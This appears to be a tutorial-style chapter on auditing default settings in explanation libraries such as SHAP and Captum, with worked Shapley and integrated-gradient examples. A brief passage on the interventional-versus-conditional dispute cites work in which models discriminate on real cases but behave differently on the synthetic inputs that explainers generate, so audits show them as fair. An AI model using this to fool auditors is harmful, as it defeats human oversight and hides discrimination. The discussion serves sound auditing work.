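Defaults still make sense for beginners, who can't choose fourteen values sensibly and may make a model worse by trying. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) measured how much performance is lost by leaving one hyperparameter at a default while tuning the others. Across 59 datasets, they found that for some hyperparameters the default did no worse than tuning, within a margin set in advance. In some cases it did better than a search with a limited number of tries. This is reassuring for students with little time or computing power. However, the researchers used their own procedure to derive reasonable defaults, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to the defaults in a given library.

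How well defaults work also depends on the question. Weerts and colleagues studied how well algorithms predict, while *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) studied how well they estimate the effect of an action, such as a treatment, on different people. Defaults often did badly at the second task, and tuning arguably mattered more than the choice of algorithm, though results on one of the datasets were less clear. Many safety questions resemble the causal case because a model can predict well while its estimate of the quantity of interest is badly wrong. There seems to be no comparable study of the defaults in safety libraries.

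### Auditing a default

A student can find out whether a default matters without becoming an expert on the library. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the arguments that the call leaves out, with their defaults and the library's version. In Python, `inspect.signature(SVC)` prints the arguments and defaults, and scikit-learn models have a `get_params()` method that returns the values in use.
2. Find out where each value came from. The reference page may say when it last changed, and the project's history on GitHub usually leads to the discussion. Montandon and colleagues found no stated reason for 17 of their 93 changes, so "no reason found" is an acceptable entry.
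3. Vary the value. Good candidates are an older default, the setting from the original paper and one deliberately extreme value. The student should write these down before running anything.
4. Record whether the conclusion changes. A score that moves from 0.81 to 0.83 matters only if the conclusion depends on that difference.

Take a student using scikit-learn 0.21 who has concluded that `SVC` can't sort newsgroup posts by topic. The record might begin like this:

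| Argument left out | Default | Origin | Other values tried | Does the conclusion change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gamma` | `auto` | Maintainers' choice, replaced in version 0.22 | `scale` | Yes, accuracy rises from 0.05 to 0.82 |
| `kernel` | `rbf` | Not yet traced | None | Unknown |

Fourteen arguments with three values each give almost 4.8 million combinations, too many to test. Changing one argument at a time takes only 28 runs beyond the original, but it will miss cases where two settings matter only together. Even 28 runs may be too many when each one trains a language model. The student should then start with the arguments that define the question, such as what the method compares an input with or how strongly it attacks the model, and leave those that affect only speed or appearance until last.

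*Interpretable Machine Learning for Predicting Radiation-Induced Hypothyroidism in Head and Neck Cancer* used data from 256 patients to develop its models. It began with default settings and listed them all in an appendix. For the best model, the study then tried three values for each of two settings. The best combination improved AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, by only 0.01, so the study kept the defaults. This is a sound audit of predictive performance, but it doesn't show whether the model's explanations would also have stayed the same, because a different model can reach a similar AUC by relying on different features. To audit an explanation, a student would need to record the feature ranking in each run.

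A partial audit of default settings is useful even when a full one is impractical. *A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance* compared methods for predicting how long patients go before an event. It used default settings in all 1,000 repetitions because the researchers lacked the computing power to tune the models each time. They explained this, warned that performance might suffer, and tuned the models on smaller samples of stroke patients to see what difference tuning made.

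Reporting takes the least work. *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies* advises authors to state whether they tuned anything, which default values they used and their final settings. A student can report the same details in a short table, and should do so even when the audit found nothing.

An audit can turn into a search for the best-looking answer. Someone who tries ten values and reports only the most flattering result ends up with a less trustworthy one than if they had kept the default. The risk is greatest in comparisons. *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation* (2017) describes a fictional Muppet scientist whose new algorithm compares better or worse with established ones depending on how he sets their parameters. The paper argues that researchers should stop using default settings in such tests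 because they bias the comparison. A safety project can make the same mistake by tuning a defence carefully and leaving the attack at its default, which makes the defence look strong partly because nobody tried very hard to break it.

### Coding assistants as a new carrier

Many students now get the function call from a coding assistant instead of a tutorial page. The assistant's model was trained on published code, including old tutorials, so it can suggest an outdated call long after the maintainers have corrected the page.

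Earlier models often predicted deprecated library calls, which are calls that maintainers have marked for removal. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a test in which 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes the problem mainly to the age of the training data.

Giving models the current documentation helps, but it did not solve the problem for the models tested. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write a working example for each of 270 changes to Python libraries, including scikit-learn and PyTorch, from after the models' training data ended. With only a short description of the change, about 75% of the answers at least attempted the new call, and 42.55% of those ran. When the researchers added the full documentation, 66.36%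 ran. Asking the models to reason first or check their own code also improved the results.

Outdated knowledge was only part of the problem. Among the answers that failed to adopt a change, 16.4% used the old call, while 42.1% left out the relevant call. The models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, were also weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current agent can run its code, read the error and try again. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how often a student's assistant fails today. Even access to current information isn't always enough. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the web and still failed to find the right call for a mathematical function in a particular version of PyTorch.

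Defaults are harder for an agent to get right than outdated calls. Calling a removed function stops the code with an error the agent can see, but code affected by a changed default still runs and prints a number. An agent that reruns the newsgroup script until it works would stop after the first attempt in either version, whether the script printed 0.05 or 0.82. A capable agent might find 0.05 suspicious, but a change from 0.78 to 0.82 would give it no reason to look further. None of these studies measured how often assistants leave out arguments that affect a safety result, which would be more useful for a teacher to know.

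*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) suggests how an assistant might treat default settings. It tested four coding agents from two providers on small web programming tasks that each had two acceptable solutions. With no earlier code to follow, the agents chose the same solution in 359 of 360 runs, usually the more direct one. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, they switched to it, also in 359 of 360 runs.

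These choices were about style in web code, not settings in a safety library, so the lesson for teaching is likely but not certain. If thirty students ask an assistant for a SHAP example from an empty folder, they may all get nearly the same short call. Agreement between their results would then be weak evidence that they are right. If the lecturer gives them a starter notebook that sets the important arguments explicitly, the assistant will probably do the same.

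Library maintainers have started to write for agents as well as people. At the top of the *Paper Index*, Hugging Face explains how to read any of the listed papers from the command line and calls this "particularly handy for coding agents". An agent can then check a setting against the paper it came from, which few students do by hand.

In the release post for TRL 1.0, Hugging Face complains that people still judge training by "vibes", watching a few curves, reading some samples and persuading themselves that the run is working. The maintainers plan to have the library examine the run itself and print warnings that a beginner can act on and an agent can parse. They give three examples. When GPU memory is mostly empty, the warning suggests raising the batch size from 4 to 16. When all the answers in a group get nearly the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from, it suggests revising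 the reward function. When too many updates are larger than the method allows, it suggests a lower learning rate.

Such warnings could prompt students to reconsider a default before it reaches their report, because they appear while the student is looking at the result and name the setting to change. They would also give the maintainers' judgement more influence, since an agent may apply a suggestion without asking anyone. All three examples are about whether training runs efficiently and stably. The maintainers also want to detect when a model is over-optimising its verifier, the automatic check that supplies the reward, which is closer to a safety concern. A warning that a default doesn't suit the student's question would be much harder to write, because the library has no access to that question.

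## What SHAP's tutorials teach about explaining predictions

The SHAP setting most worth auditing is how the library handles features it treats as unknown. A Shapley value compares a model's output with and without a feature, but a trained model needs a value for every input, so someone has to choose what replaces the missing feature's value. SHAP's maintainers make that choice in a few lines of their introductory notebook, and it can change which feature looks most important.

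### The Shapley formula

When SHAP explains a prediction, the players in the game are the model's d input features. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in S have known values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains that this weight is the share of all d! orderings in which the members of S come first and i comes directly after them. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in average output when i is added to S. A student can therefore compute a Shapley value by putting the features in every possible order, revealing them one at a time, and averaging the change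 that feature i makes.

Two features have only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ is the empty set. The scores always add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Shapley proved that no other rule combines this property with three further ones, which Laberge and Pequignot illustrate with salaries. An employee who never adds anything earns nothing, two equally productive employees earn the same, and someone who works for two companies earns the sum of what each would pay.

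The scores are less settled than the proof suggests. The proof assumes v is given and doesn't show how to build it from a model, which is the step researchers dispute. The formula also takes a lot of computation. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so SHAP uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model and sampling for the rest.

### The introductory notebook in order

*An introduction to explainable AI with Shapley values* is the first of three notebooks in SHAP's *Topical Overviews*. The maintainers begin with a linear regression that predicts California house prices from eight features, such as local income and the age of the houses. They show why a coefficient is a poor measure of a feature's importance. If age were recorded in minutes instead of years, its coefficient would shrink by a factor of 525,600, but the model would make the same predictions.

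They then draw a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. In a linear model this is a straight line, and the SHAP value is the height of the line at the house's own value minus the average prediction:

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

Here βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ is the feature's average in the background data. If the coefficient for income is 0.4, this area's income is 5, and the average is 4, income gets a score of 0.4. Changing the units changes the coefficient and the distance from the average in opposite directions, so the score stays the same. This is the best part of the notebook because a student can check every number with a calculator before trusting the library with a harder model.

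The tutorial next uses a waterfall chart to show additivity. The chart starts at the average prediction, adds one bar per feature and ends at the prediction for this house. The tutorial then replaces the model's straight lines with curves but still adds up separate effects, so students can still read the scores from the plots. After that, it trains a boosted tree model, which adds up many small decision trees and lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Removing one simplification at a time helps students see why the scores get harder to interpret.

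The fourth model is a logistic regression that predicts whether a person in census data has a high income. The maintainers explain it twice, once in probabilities and once in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The log-odds charts show straight lines again, while the probability charts show interactions between features.

Two features that don't interact in log-odds can still interact in probability, where the contribution of each depends on whether the other is already present. Suppose a person's prediction starts at log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.50, and two features each add 2 to the log-odds. Adding the first feature raises the probability to 0.88, and adding the second raises it to 0.98. Whichever feature is added first contributes 0.38 and the other contributes 0.10, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.24.

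Students need this lesson because the units of the scores differ between models. According to SHAP's reference page for `TreeExplainer`, scores for an XGBoost classifier are in log-odds by default, while scores for scikit-learn's random forest are in probabilities. A score of 0.4 from one therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.4 from the other. The same page also cautions users that the XGBoost scores won't add up to the output of `predict_proba` until they convert the total.

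The explanations become sparse after logistic regression. The maintainers train a boosted tree classifier on the census data and show several ways to summarise its scores across many people, mostly with code followed by a chart. The section on correlated features contains only code, which groups the features with a clustering function and draws the same bar chart with different cutoffs. A student who runs it sees brackets joining some of the features, but gets no explanation of what the brackets mean, how to choose a cutoff or how correlation affects the scores.

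The next overview, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, gives the missing explanation of the brackets. Two features that join early carry much the same information about the outcome, so the model could have used either. The introductory notebook ends with an example of a language model that classifies film reviews, again presented mostly in code.

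### What "absent" means

Just after the first partial dependence plots, the tutorial introduces an important choice between two definitions of v(S). Under conditioning, v(S) is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Under intervention, it is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where "do" means that someone sets the known values directly. In practice, the library keeps those values fixed and fills in the others from the background data, even when the resulting combination is unrealistic. Researchers also call the first version observational and the second marginal.

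The maintainers recommend intervention in most cases because it shows how the model would behave if someone changed its inputs and because it is much easier to compute. They use it for the rest of the notebook. This choice is defensible, but they don't show a case where the two definitions disagree, so a beginner has little reason to remember that there was a choice.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal: both are 1 half the time and both are 0 otherwise. The task is to explain why the output at (1,1) is 1 when the average output is 0.5.

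| Known features | v under intervention | v under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Under intervention, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ free to be 0 or 1, so the average stays at 0.5. Under conditioning, seeing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 as well. The two-feature formula then gives these credits:

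- Intervention: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
- Conditioning: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and φ₂ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, as they must. Someone who wants to know which inputs the program uses will prefer the first answer, but the second may suit someone asking which measurements carry the information behind the prediction, since x₂ would have worked just as well as x₁.

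### How background data changes the method for trees

With tree models, an argument that seems to be about data also chooses the method. `TreeExplainer` handles decision trees and ensembles of them, and the general call `shap.Explainer` selects it automatically when it recognises such a model. Its `feature_perturbation` argument defaults to `auto`. Under this setting the library uses intervention if the user passes background data and a different rule, `tree_path_dependent`, if not. The following two calls can therefore give different scores for the same prediction:

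`shap.TreeExplainer(model)`

`shap.TreeExplainer(model, background)`

A student could easily take the second for a more careful version of the first.

The tree-path rule needs no background data because the trained model stores how many training rows went down each branch. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and follows the matching branch when a split uses a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows.

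Suppose a tree computes x₁ AND x₂, so its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. It splits on x₁ first, then splits on x₂ only in the branch where x₁ = 1. The training data has eight rows: (1,1) three times, (1,0) once, (0,1) once and (0,0) three times. The average output is 3/8, or 0.375, and the prediction to explain is again the one at (1,1).

With the eight rows as background data, fixing x₁ at 1 leaves x₂ to vary. It is 1 in four of the eight rows, so v({1}) is 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for v({2}), and the credits are equal:

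φ₁ = φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.375) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.3125

Without background data, knowing that x₁ is 1 sends the algorithm down the right-hand branch. Three of the four training rows there have x₂ = 1, so v({1}) rises to 0.75. If only x₂ is known, the algorithm has to take both branches at the top. Half the weight goes to the branch with x₁ = 0, where the output is 0, and half to the other, where x₂ = 1 leads to an output of 1. That makes v({2}) 0.5, and the credits are no longer equal:

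φ₁ = ½(0.75 − 0.375) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.4375

φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.375) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.1875

Both methods distribute the same total of 0.625, so SHAP's built-in check that the scores add up to the model's output passes either way. But the call without background data gives x₁ more than twice the credit of x₂, even though the two features play identical roles in the function and the data. This happens because the tree splits on x₁ first. A tree that split on x₂ first would make the same predictions, but the two credits would be swapped. Both features divide these rows equally well, so the training algorithm has to break a tie, and a different random seed might reverse the ranking.

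The tree-path result also differs from conditioning, although researchers often group the two together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) classifies the tree-path method as conditional because it estimates conditional averages from the training counts. Exact conditioning on the eight rows gives 0.75 for both v({1}) and v({2}), so both credits are 0.3125. The tree-path rule agrees with conditioning when x₁ is known and with intervention when only x₂ is known.

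The earlier example, f = x₁, wouldn't show any of this in `TreeExplainer`. A tree for that function never splits on x₂, so both calls give x₂ a score of zero. Kumar and colleagues point out more generally that a tree holds no information about the distribution of features it doesn't use.

The choice of background rows matters too. Laberge and Pequignot explain an AND function against a single reference point that fails both conditions, and each feature gets a credit of 0.5. The 0.3125 above is an average of such comparisons:

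| Background row | Times in the data | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For x₁, the average is (3 × 0.5 + 1)/8, which is 0.3125. A student who passed only the (0,0) rows would get 0.5 for each feature, and one who passed only the (1,1) rows would get zero. Each result is correct but compares the prediction with a different group, so a report that gives the scores should also describe the group.

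SHAP's maintainers recommend between 100 and 1,000 random background rows for intervention, and running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The library may use only a sample of the rows it receives. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, added a log message for when this happens, according to SHAP's release notes. Python normally hides messages at that level, so most students won't see it.

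The `auto` option arrived in version 0.47, on 5 March 2025. Until then the stated default was `interventional`. The change probably didn't alter many old results, because an older SHAP reference page already lists the tree-path rule as the default when the user passes no data. Laberge and Pequignot also described the interventional method in 2022 as the one used whenever practitioners supply a reference dataset. The new name mainly made existing behaviour easier to see. The maintainers plan to go further and raise an error when a user asks for `interventional` without background data.

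Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds can also change the averaging rule, because `TreeExplainer` supports probabilities only under intervention. If a student follows the introductory notebook's advice about units and asks for probabilities, a change in the ranking of features could come from either the new units or the new averaging rule. To separate the two effects, the student can first add background data while keeping log-odds, and then change the units.

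SHAP's introductory notebook passes in background data when explaining its tree models, but the code by Dillon and colleagues, also in the library's overviews, calls `shap.Explainer(model)` with only the model. A student who reads the two in order switches from the interventional method to the tree-path-dependent one without being told.

### What KernelExplainer leaves out by default

`KernelExplainer` works with any model because it only needs to give the model inputs and read the outputs. It uses the interventional approach, replacing absent features with values from the background data. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Two default settings determine how much of this calculation it does.

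The first is the number of feature sets it tries, which SHAP's current reference page gives as twice the number of features plus 2,048. For a model with thirty features, that is 2,108 of more than a billion possible sets, so the scores are estimates that can vary from run to run. Each set also requires one model call per background row, so explaining one prediction with 100 background rows takes about 210,000 calls. This is why the maintainers suggest summarising a large background dataset first.

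The second default, `l1_reg`, is easier to miss. Since version 0.47.0 its value has been `num_features(10)`, which makes the library select ten features and estimate scores only for those. All other features get a score of zero, so in the thirty-feature model at least twenty features would get no credit, even if the model uses some of them slightly.

This can mislead a student who then draws the default waterfall chart, where the tenth bar combines twenty-one of the thirty features. Because `KernelExplainer` has selected only ten features, at most one of those twenty-one has a nonzero score, so the tenth bar will usually be short. The student may conclude that the model depends on only a few features, when the two defaults together created that impression. Setting `l1_reg` to `num_features(30)` removes the limit, though small scores may then be noisy.

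The older default, `auto`, selected features only when the library had tried less than 20% of the possible feature sets. With thirteen features, 2,074 samples cover about a quarter of the 8,190 sets that are neither empty nor complete, so the old default kept all thirteen features, while the new one drops at least three. With eleven features, the sampling budget is large enough to cover every set, which makes selection unnecessary, but the current default keeps only ten features.

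The maintainers announced this change long before they made it. The notes for version 0.28.0, from January 2019, describe the old setting as being phased out. A tutorial page from the explanation toolkit Contextual AI still shows the warning users saw, with the new behaviour due "in the next version (v0.29)". That version came out in May 2019, but the default didn't change until almost six years later. The 0.47.0 release notes don't list the change among the breaking changes.

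The method's name doesn't specify these settings, so two students who both write "we used Kernel SHAP" may have run quite different calculations. For example, the R package kernelshap also implements Kernel SHAP, but by default it calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background rows.

### The dispute over the right average

Janzing and colleagues argue that intervention is the correct definition because the model's inputs cause its output. A customer's real income may be correlated with age, but an analyst can change the number in the income field without changing any other input. To find out what that input does, the analyst should change it and let the others vary as they normally would. Conditioning mixes the effect of one input with those of correlated inputs, which is why x₂ was credited with 0.25 in a model that doesn't use it.

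The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defined its scores using the conditional average, but the software used the intervention average as an easier approximation. Several groups then tried to approximate the conditional average better. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop these efforts, arguing that the software was already computing the right quantity and that the theory behind it was wrong. `TreeExplainer`'s reference page now cites their paper for its interventional option.

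Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests, which are less persuasive than their argument. They ran linear models 1,000 times on simulated data and again on smartphone sensor readings, and compared each score with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The interventional score came closer. But for a linear model, that benchmark is the interventional Shapley value, and SHAP's notebook gives the same formula. The tests therefore confirm that the software computes what Janzing and colleagues wanted, but not that they wanted the right thing.

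The main objection to intervention is that it gives the model impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third with a value from another row almost always breaks that rule, so the model makes predictions for inputs unlike any in its training data. Those predictions then affect the explanation of an ordinary input.

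Someone can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that `KernelExplainer` creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. A defender of intervention can rightly reply that behaviour on strange inputs is still the model's behaviour, but that doesn't help an auditor whose only evidence is the misleading chart.

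Conditioning avoids impossible inputs but has drawbacks. An exact calculation requires knowing how the features relate to one another for every possible subset, and any practical method has to estimate this with another model, which may be wrong. The scores also depend on which columns the analyst includes. In the f = x₁ example, adding a third feature that copies the first two cuts every conditional credit from 0.25 to about 0.17, even though the model and its predictions stay the same. Intervention would still give x₁ its full 0.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that with conditional scores, two fairness audits of the same function could disagree if only one of them included a column that duplicates a sensitive feature.

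Giving credit to an unused feature can still be useful. A lender may remove ethnicity from its model but keep a postcode that predicts it. Intervention gives ethnicity a score of zero, while conditioning can reveal the connection. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model of mortality without body mass index. Conditioning still gave the index noticeable credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They add that a plain correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.

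Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's creator Scott Lundberg, argue that the right definition depends on the analyst's question, because intervention is "true to the model" and conditioning is "true to the data". They support each choice with one experiment.

In the first, they trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They conclude that the interventional ranking is better for an applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's decision. But the test favours that ranking, because setting one input to its average while leaving the others alone is itself an intervention. A real applicant can't change their age, and may not be able to change their income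 without changing other things too.

The second experiment used gene activity data from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional Shapley values. A biologist looking for genes to test would rather see the whole correlated group than only the gene the lasso kept.

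They also found that an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features during training, recovered the genes about as well with interventional scores. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even when the question is about the data, changing the model may be more practical than changing the explanation method.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that choosing by purpose is enough, because some problems remain under both definitions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even when one value is far larger than the others. A high score also doesn't show which way to change a feature to increase the output. Suppose f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. A person at x = 1 gets an output of 2 against an average of 0, so x gets a credit of +2. That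 person might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum. Kumar and colleagues also cite a user study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third definition, which accounts for how the features affect each other in the world. It shows that when a hidden common cause links two features, this definition gives the same scores as intervention. When each feature influences the other, it gives the same scores as conditioning. In the f = x₁ example, if x₂ causes x₁, then setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal 1, and both features get 0.25. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so the scores go back to 0.5 and 0. The method gives a clear reason for each answer, but it requires causal knowledge that an analyst may not have.

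*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as controversial, and compares the two on prediction tasks from US census data. It also classifies work by Aas and by Frye as interventional, whereas Chen and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both classify it as conditional. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends intervention for models that use few features and conditioning where inputs are highly correlated. Because specialists apply the labels differently, a student's report should describe how the software filled in the absent features, not just name the version used.

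The interventional version is the better starting point for most safety work on a particular model, because the usual question is what the model does with its inputs. The student should then check whether a sample of the artificial rows could exist. If many could not, the scores partly reflect the model's predictions for impossible cases. In an audit for hidden substitutes, though, the student should also include the conditional version or a simple correlation table with the SHAP chart.

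### The library's warning about causes

The word "intervention" can also mislead students. In SHAP it means changing a number that goes into the model, not changing the person or object that the number describes. Janzing and colleagues say explicitly that their argument concerns only cause and effect inside the technical system. A student who reads in the notebook that SHAP shows what happens when someone changes the inputs could easily miss this difference.

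Dillon and colleagues address this mistake directly in an article that is easy to find, as the second of three overviews. They simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription business and train an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who will renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of each feature and can plot it over the SHAP scores.

| Feature | What the SHAP scores suggest | True effect on renewal |
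|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Customers who report more bugs renew more | Reporting has none; encountering bugs lowers renewal |
| Discount | Larger discounts go with fewer renewals | Small and positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending goes with more renewals | None |
| Sales calls | A weak positive effect | Positive and stronger |
| Regional economy | A better economy goes with more renewals | Positive, much as the scores suggest |

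The first two rows go wrong because the model lacks a feature for how much each customer needs the product. Customers with a strong need use it more, report more of its bugs and renew more often. Sales staff give the largest discounts to those who seem least interested. The model predicts well by using these patterns, and SHAP describes the model correctly. The error comes only when a manager uses the chart to choose a change, such as cutting discounts.

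Advertising is a different problem because the model has the features that explain it. Advertising spending follows monthly usage and recent upgrades, both of which really affect renewal, and the model uses spending as a summary of the two. Dillon and colleagues correct for this with double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewals from the other features, then tests whether the unexplained parts are related. The test gives no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same method fails for discounts, where it estimates a large negative effect, because nobody measured customers' need for the product. For discounts, they recommend an experiment or some other source of random variation.

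Sales calls look less effective than they are because they work partly by increasing a customer's other interactions with the company, and the model attributes much of their effect to those interactions. When Dillon and colleagues retrain the model with sales calls alone, the scores come closer to the true effect. A student who saw only the first chart might have advised the company to make fewer calls.

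The simulation can't show how often such errors occur in practice, since Dillon and colleagues built them in. But it is useful for teaching because the right answers are known. The function that generates the customers has an argument called `fixed`, which sets a feature to the same value for everyone. A student can use it to raise every customer's discount, count the renewals and compare the result with the SHAP chart.

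## What Captum's tutorials teach about baselines

Integrated gradients, the method Captum's tutorials use most, explains a prediction by comparing the real input with a single baseline. SHAP also makes a comparison, but it averages over background data. If the student doesn't specify a baseline for integrated gradients, Captum uses zeros. In one tutorial, those zeros represent a grey picture, and in another they represent a passenger who couldn't exist.

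### How integrated gradients works

A gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, because a network's output often levels off once the evidence is strong, and the gradient is then close to zero even for a feature the prediction depends on. Integrated gradients starts at the baseline instead, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradients along the way. For a model f, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

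IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The first factor is the distance the feature has moved, and the integral is the average gradient along the path. The attributions always satisfy a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Captum's usage guide, *Integrated Gradients*, has an example that a student can check by hand. The model is f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its output is 1 at the input (3,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). The inputs along the path between them are 3α and α, with α going from 0 to 1, so the output is ReLU(2α − 1), which stays at zero for the first half. In the second half the gradients are 1 and −1, so their averages over the whole path are ½ and −½. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5,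 which add up to the real change of 1. Using only the gradients at (3,1) would give 3 and −1, which add up to 2, twice the real change.

Software has to approximate the integral. Captum evaluates the gradient at 50 points by default, according to its reference page, *Integrated Gradients*. It can also return a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is large, the student should use more points. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an interactive article on image models, uses 500 points and suggests judging the gap against the size of the model's output.

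### One prediction, two baselines

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't help a student choose one. For example, the function f = 2x₁ + x₂ has an output of 3 at the input (0,3). Its gradients are 2 and 1 everywhere, so the integral needs no calculation.

- From a baseline of (0,0), the attributions are (0 − 0) × 2 = 0 and (3 − 0) × 1 = 3. They add up to 3, and f(0,3) − f(0,0) is also 3.
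- From a baseline of (5,3), they are (0 − 5) × 2 = −10 and (3 − 3) × 1 = 0. They add up to −10, and f(0,3) − f(5,3) is 3 − 13, also −10.

Suppose the model scores job applicants, x₁ is years of experience and x₂ is a test result. Compared with someone who has no experience and a test result of zero, this applicant's whole score comes from the test. But compared with someone who has five years' experience and the same test result, the applicant loses ten points for inexperience, and the test makes no difference. Both answers are correct, and the convergence delta is zero in both cases because it only measures whether the attributions add up to the difference between the two people's scores.

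Any feature that equals its baseline scores exactly zero, which is why x₁ scores zero in the first calculation although it has the larger coefficient. Captum's introduction on PyPI nevertheless says that a score of zero means the feature made no contribution. An example in the usage guide feeds a network the numbers 0 to 39 without giving a baseline, so Captum uses zero. The first attribution in the printed output is therefore 0.0000, as it would be for any network, but the guide doesn't explain why.

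The PyPI introduction also has a zero score, but for a different reason. In its toy model, the first feature of the second input acts through two neurons, which add 2x₁ and −2x₁ to the output, so the effects cancel. A student can find this by multiplying out the weights, but can't tell from the score alone whether the effects cancelled or the feature matched its baseline.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no attribution for a patient whose reading is zero, although such a reading would be fatal.

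### What the documentation advises

Captum's own documents differ in how much they emphasize the choice of baseline. On PyPI, the maintainers write that a zero tensor, an array filled with zeros, "can serve as a baseline for many tasks". In *Captum*, the paper that introduced the library, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) warn that the quality of several methods' results depends on a baseline that "needs to be carefully chosen by the user".

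The two statements are compatible, since zero can be a careful choice. But a beginner is much more likely to read the first, and the sample code beside it uses zeros.

Readers will find little further help with choosing a baseline. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* shows whether each method needs one. None of the eleven questions in Captum's *FAQ* is about choosing a baseline, and the only baselines in the FAQ's code are zeros. In June 2024 someone asked on PyTorch's forum how to choose baselines for data other than images, and the forum's list shows no replies.

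Other projects raise the issue briefly. Seldon's *integrated gradients imagenet*, a tutorial for a different library, explains that a black baseline always gives black areas zero attribution, then tries random noise as the baseline. The Captum page in the documentation for fastai, a library for training networks, refers readers to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* and tries several baselines in turn.

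That article compares four alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the input | No pixel matches its baseline | Contains a lot of information about the input |
| A blurred copy of the input | Removes detail in a way people find natural | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform random noise | Has no single colour to be blind to | Some pixels match by chance |
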